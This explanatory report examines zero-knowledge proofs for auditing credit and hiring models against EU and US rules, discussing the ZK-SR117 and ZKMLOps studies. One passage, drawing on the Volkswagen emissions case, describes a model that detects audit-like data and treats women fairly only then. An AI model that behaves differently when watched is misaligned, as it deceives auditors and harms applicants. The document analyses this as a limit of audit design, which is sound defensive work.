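The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative", but the Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

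The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected. A private lender's model already in service by the new date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A dated commitment could show that the model has not changed, but if it has, someone has to judge whether the change is significant.

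The amendment also added Article 4a, which already applies and lets providers use sensitive data such as race or health to look for bias. It sets strict conditions, three of which affect the design of an audit:

- The provider may use real sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be effective. A lender may therefore have to consider generated records first, despite their weaknesses.
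- No other party may receive or access the data. A zero-knowledge proof suits this condition, because the records stay with the lender. If the auditor supplies the audit set with a column for race, the auditor needs its own legal basis for collecting and sending that column.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It can then no longer open its commitment to those records or prove anything new about them, so the parties should settle which proofs they need before the deletion.

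Sex is not one of the special categories in EU data protection law, so these conditions do not cover a comparison of women and men.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, used to recognise an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a practice neutral on its face could break the law if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without a legitimate business justification. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau had already stopped using it and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

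The change may not last. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* mentions a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two civil-society groups filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. A gap in approval rates therefore matters more for a mortgage lender than for a credit card company.

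Bank supervisors also changed their guidance on models on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The new guidance names no fairness measure and contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which supervises national banks, announces the same change and withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

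New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, comes closest to stating a predicate that a proof could verify. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates needs an independent bias audit no more than a year old and must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The city prescribes this calculation but sets no passing score, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 for some group complies with the audit requirement if it publishes the result. It could still be liable under other laws.

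| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is there a number to prove? | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies to credit and hiring from 2 December 2027 | No | Whether the data are representative enough and the measures against bias appropriate |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force, but Regulation B no longer includes the effects test; lawsuits pending | No | Whether the lender treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected ground |
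| Fair Housing Act | In force, including liability for effects | No | Whether a practice causes a disparity, has a good reason and has a fairer alternative |
| US guidance on model risk | In effect since 17 April 2026, not binding | No | Whether the bank's experts examine its models well enough |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | A formula, but no passing score | Whether the law covers the tool, and whether the auditor is independent |

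### Why a small gap does not settle a case

A disparate-impact case against a lender normally has three stages. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose.

A parity gap is relevant mainly to the first stage, so a certificate that the gap is below five points may not decide a case. A lender with a four-point gap could still lose if it ignored an equally accurate model with a one-point gap. Even a ten-point gap could be lawful if it results from differences in income and debt, and no fairer model predicts repayment as well.

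A zero-knowledge proof can show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose the lender's model makes correct predictions for 80 per cent of past customers and has a gap of five points between groups. Someone who has trained a model with the same accuracy and a gap of two points could commit to that model and prove both figures on the same records, without revealing the model.

Proving that no such alternative exists is far harder. Even a model with only 30 adjustable weights, each with two possible values, has about a billion versions to compare. A lender could instead prove that it tried 200 candidates from an agreed list and, among those within half a point of the best accuracy, chose the one with the smallest gap. The court would still have to decide whether 200 candidates were enough and whether staying within half a point of the best accuracy justified any extra disparity.

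Some methods of passing a fairness audit could break US law. OATH lets a lender use a different cut-off for each group to reduce the gap in approval rates. A US lender that required a higher score from men than from women would be treating applicants differently by sex, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids. A valid proof that the lender had applied those cut-offs would be evidence against it. Confidential-PROFITT uses customers' sex during training but does not need it to decide on an application, and its legality is less clear.

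A supervisor looking for intentional discrimination needs evidence of the developers' intent. A lender can prove that its committed model does not receive race as an input, but this proof does not show why the developers included postcodes.

### ZK-SR117: a test on mortgage data

ZK-SR117, which Uddin and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most detailed attempt to connect a proof to US bank supervision. Mortgages are convenient for this purpose because lenders have to report applicants' race and sex. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking about either.

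They took 409,905 applications for ordinary home-purchase loans in 2022 and trained a logistic regression on three-quarters of them. The model's inputs were income, loan amount, the ratio of debt to income and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. From the remaining quarter they drew 32,768 applications, keeping the shares of white and nonwhite applicants fixed, and divided them into 32 batches.

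For each batch, the software proved the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group. The 32 proofs took just under four seconds each, or about two minutes in total. An examiner could check them all in less than two seconds, after downloading 25 megabytes. The resulting parity gap of 0.0624 was within 0.0029 of the true value.

Anyone who checks the proofs sees the counts and therefore the exact gap. The paper estimates that each audit reveals at most one bit, but this assumes that the bank publishes only a pass or fail result, which would require a further proof about the total.

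The researchers use 0.05 as an example limit. By a rough calculation from their sampling error, their test would flag any model with a measured gap above about 0.059, including this one. A flag would be a reason to investigate, and perhaps evidence for the first stage of a disparate-impact case. The lender could reply that income and debt are legitimate grounds for refusing a mortgage.

They also proved the model's calibration error, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes. These proofs took about 15 seconds per batch. The proven error was 0.334, within 0.0004 of a direct calculation on the same applications.

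An error of 33 percentage points is very large. The model's probabilities may have been that far off on average, but the formula may also be at fault. It compares the number of correct predictions with the sum of the predicted probabilities, and the description doesn't make clear which probabilities these are. Suppose they are probabilities of approval, and the model gives each of 100 applicants a 10 per cent chance. If lenders approve ten of them, the probabilities match the outcome perfectly. But if the model predicts refusal for all 100, it is right 90 times, and the formula gives an error of 80 percentage points. The proof is valid whether the model or the formula is at fault, so an examiner has to read the formula as well as check the proof.

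The mortgage data also don't record who repaid, so the test compares the model with earlier lenders' decisions. But a supervisor would want to know whether the model predicts defaults.

### What ZK-SR117 only proposes

Uddin and colleagues also tested a rule for cleaning the data. This rule and the two figures are three of the nine controls they propose to turn into proofs or other cryptographic evidence.

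| Control | What the bank would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The model separates approvals from refusals about as well as an approved benchmark | Proposed |
| Outcomes analysis | The calibration error is within a limit | Figure proved on real data |
| Stress testing | Small changes to an application change the score only a little | Proposed |
| Fair lending | The difference between groups is within a limit | Parity gap proved on real data |
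| Monitoring | Recent applicants resemble those in the validation data | Proposed |
| Independent validation | A named reviewer outside the development team signed the report | Proposed |
| Documentation | Hashes link the versions of the model, data and limits | Proposed |
| Effective challenge | The bank's risk team has not withdrawn approval | Proposed |
| Data cleaning | The bank applied a published rule to extreme values | Applied to real data |

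The software also lacks parts of the audit procedure. It builds the model's weights into the keys for making and checking proofs, instead of using a separate commitment. These keys do distinguish between versions of the model, since the software rejected an old proof when the researchers retrained the model and checked the proof with the new key. But an examiner cannot use the key to confirm that weights disclosed later are the ones used in the proof.

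The sampling is less secure. It used a fixed, published string to select the applications, whereas the full design would use an unpredictable public random number. The bank also does not commit to the whole file of applications before the draw, so it could remove inconvenient ones. Uddin and colleagues propose that banks publish this commitment when they file their required mortgage reports, which would make later changes to the file easier to detect.

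The software also could not process an XGBoost model, a type of model lenders commonly use. It rejected even a model of ten small trees because it had no way to represent the trees.

Cryptography can only partly cover controls that depend on people. A signature shows that a reviewer approved a report, but not that she read it carefully. The researchers say sham independent reviews are arguably the main way oversight of bank models fails, and they do not claim to solve this problem.

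ZK-SR117 takes its name and its list of controls from SR 11-7, which supervisors withdrew four months before the paper appeared. Much of the list could be adapted, since the new guidance still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. But the new guidance leaves the methods to each bank. It also relies on "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed, and a proof alone cannot satisfy that requirement.

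Proofs have a more immediate use for a bank that buys its model from a vendor. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but it still expects banks to validate the models they buy. The vendor could commit to its model and then prove how well it performs on records that the bank chooses afterwards. The bank would get evidence of performance without seeing the model, but it would still need to understand how the vendor designed it.

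### ZKMLOps: proofs in a company's routine

ZK-SR117 starts from a supervisor's list of controls. ZKMLOps, which Scaramuzza and colleagues first released in October 2025 and later revised, starts from the company's own process for building and running models. It distinguishes four points at which a company might need a proof:

- *Data preparation*: the company collected, cleaned and labelled the data as agreed.
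- *Training and testing*: the training followed the stated procedure, or the finished model reached a stated accuracy or fairness score.
- *Use*: the approved model produced a particular result.
- *Monitoring*: the model's accuracy has not fallen since its release, and its inputs have not changed too much.

Before an audit, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer write down the audit's purpose, the stage, the file to examine and the proof system. They choose the proof system based on five properties, including whether anyone can check its proofs, whether it needs a secret setup and whether it would resist attacks by a quantum computer. The framework then stores the necessary files and runs the proof software in the right order. Because it keeps the audit process separate from any one proof system, a company can change systems without rebuilding the rest.

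In the financial-risk case, an auditor wants to know whether a bank's approved model produced a particular result from approved data. The bank proves this without revealing the model or the data. The auditor then assesses whether the result meets the legal requirement. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe proofs as one input to a compliance decision, a more modest and realistic aim than automatic certification.

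They find that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to on-demand audits, when an auditor asks about a limited number of results and needs strong guarantees. In their measurements, each proof for a small credit network took 0.74 seconds, so proving a million decisions would take almost nine days of computing. For a constant stream of decisions, they discuss IMMACULATE, a system that proves a random sample and links the rest in a chain of hashes. ZKMLOps adds a roughly constant delay, which matters less as the proofs take longer.

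Scaramuzza and colleagues compare deceptive AI to Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. A proof that the same model runs in the audit and in service would not prevent this kind of deception. The cars used the same software in both situations, but it detected test conditions. A lender could likewise commit to a model that treats women fairly only when the applications look like audit data. The auditor therefore needs realistic records, or checks on real decisions, in addition to the proof.

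### Reasons and the right to object

A US lender that refuses an application must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. A proof of inference shows her that the certified model refused her, but not why. Suppose the lender says her debts were too high, at 45 per cent of her income. It could add a proof that the same model would have approved her at 36 per cent. She would then know that the stated reason affected the decision. But a slightly larger deposit might also have changed the outcome, so someone still has to decide which reasons count as the main ones.

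EU law goes further for decisions made entirely by computer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally ask for human review of such a decision, give their own view and contest the result. In a 2025 case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court and cannot substitute a zero-knowledge proof. The authority or court then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

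A proof also doesn't help an applicant whose data is wrong. If a credit bureau reports a debt that she has already repaid, the lender can run the certified model correctly on that false record and produce a valid proof. To contest a refusal based on that record, she needs to see the record and reach someone who can correct it.

### Proofs before regulators and courts

A regulator with the power to inspect a model may see little reason to accept a proof instead. The AI Act, for example, gives supervisory authorities access to the training and test data of high-risk systems. A plaintiff in a US lawsuit can ask the court to order disclosure, with limits on who may see the material. A proof is more useful for checking new versions of the model between inspections.

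Courts may find commitments easier to use than proofs. US federal courts allow a qualified person to authenticate a copy of electronic data by certifying that its hash matches the original's. A court could check an opened commitment, as in Kroll's scheme, similarly. With a zero-knowledge proof, an expert would have to explain the statement being proved, the software and the assumptions behind them, and the other side could challenge each.

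Regulators would also need new systems. Uddin and colleagues propose a public registry for random draws and proofs, along with signing keys for examiners. Neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve has these systems in place.

Regulators could consider such evidence in two settings before deciding whether to rely on it. The OCC said in April 2026 that US bank supervisors planned to ask for comments on managing model risk, including banks' use of AI. By 2 August 2027, every EU member state must have a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. A lender could submit a proof in a sandbox while an inspector examines the same model directly. Comparing the two would show what the inspector finds that the proof leaves out.
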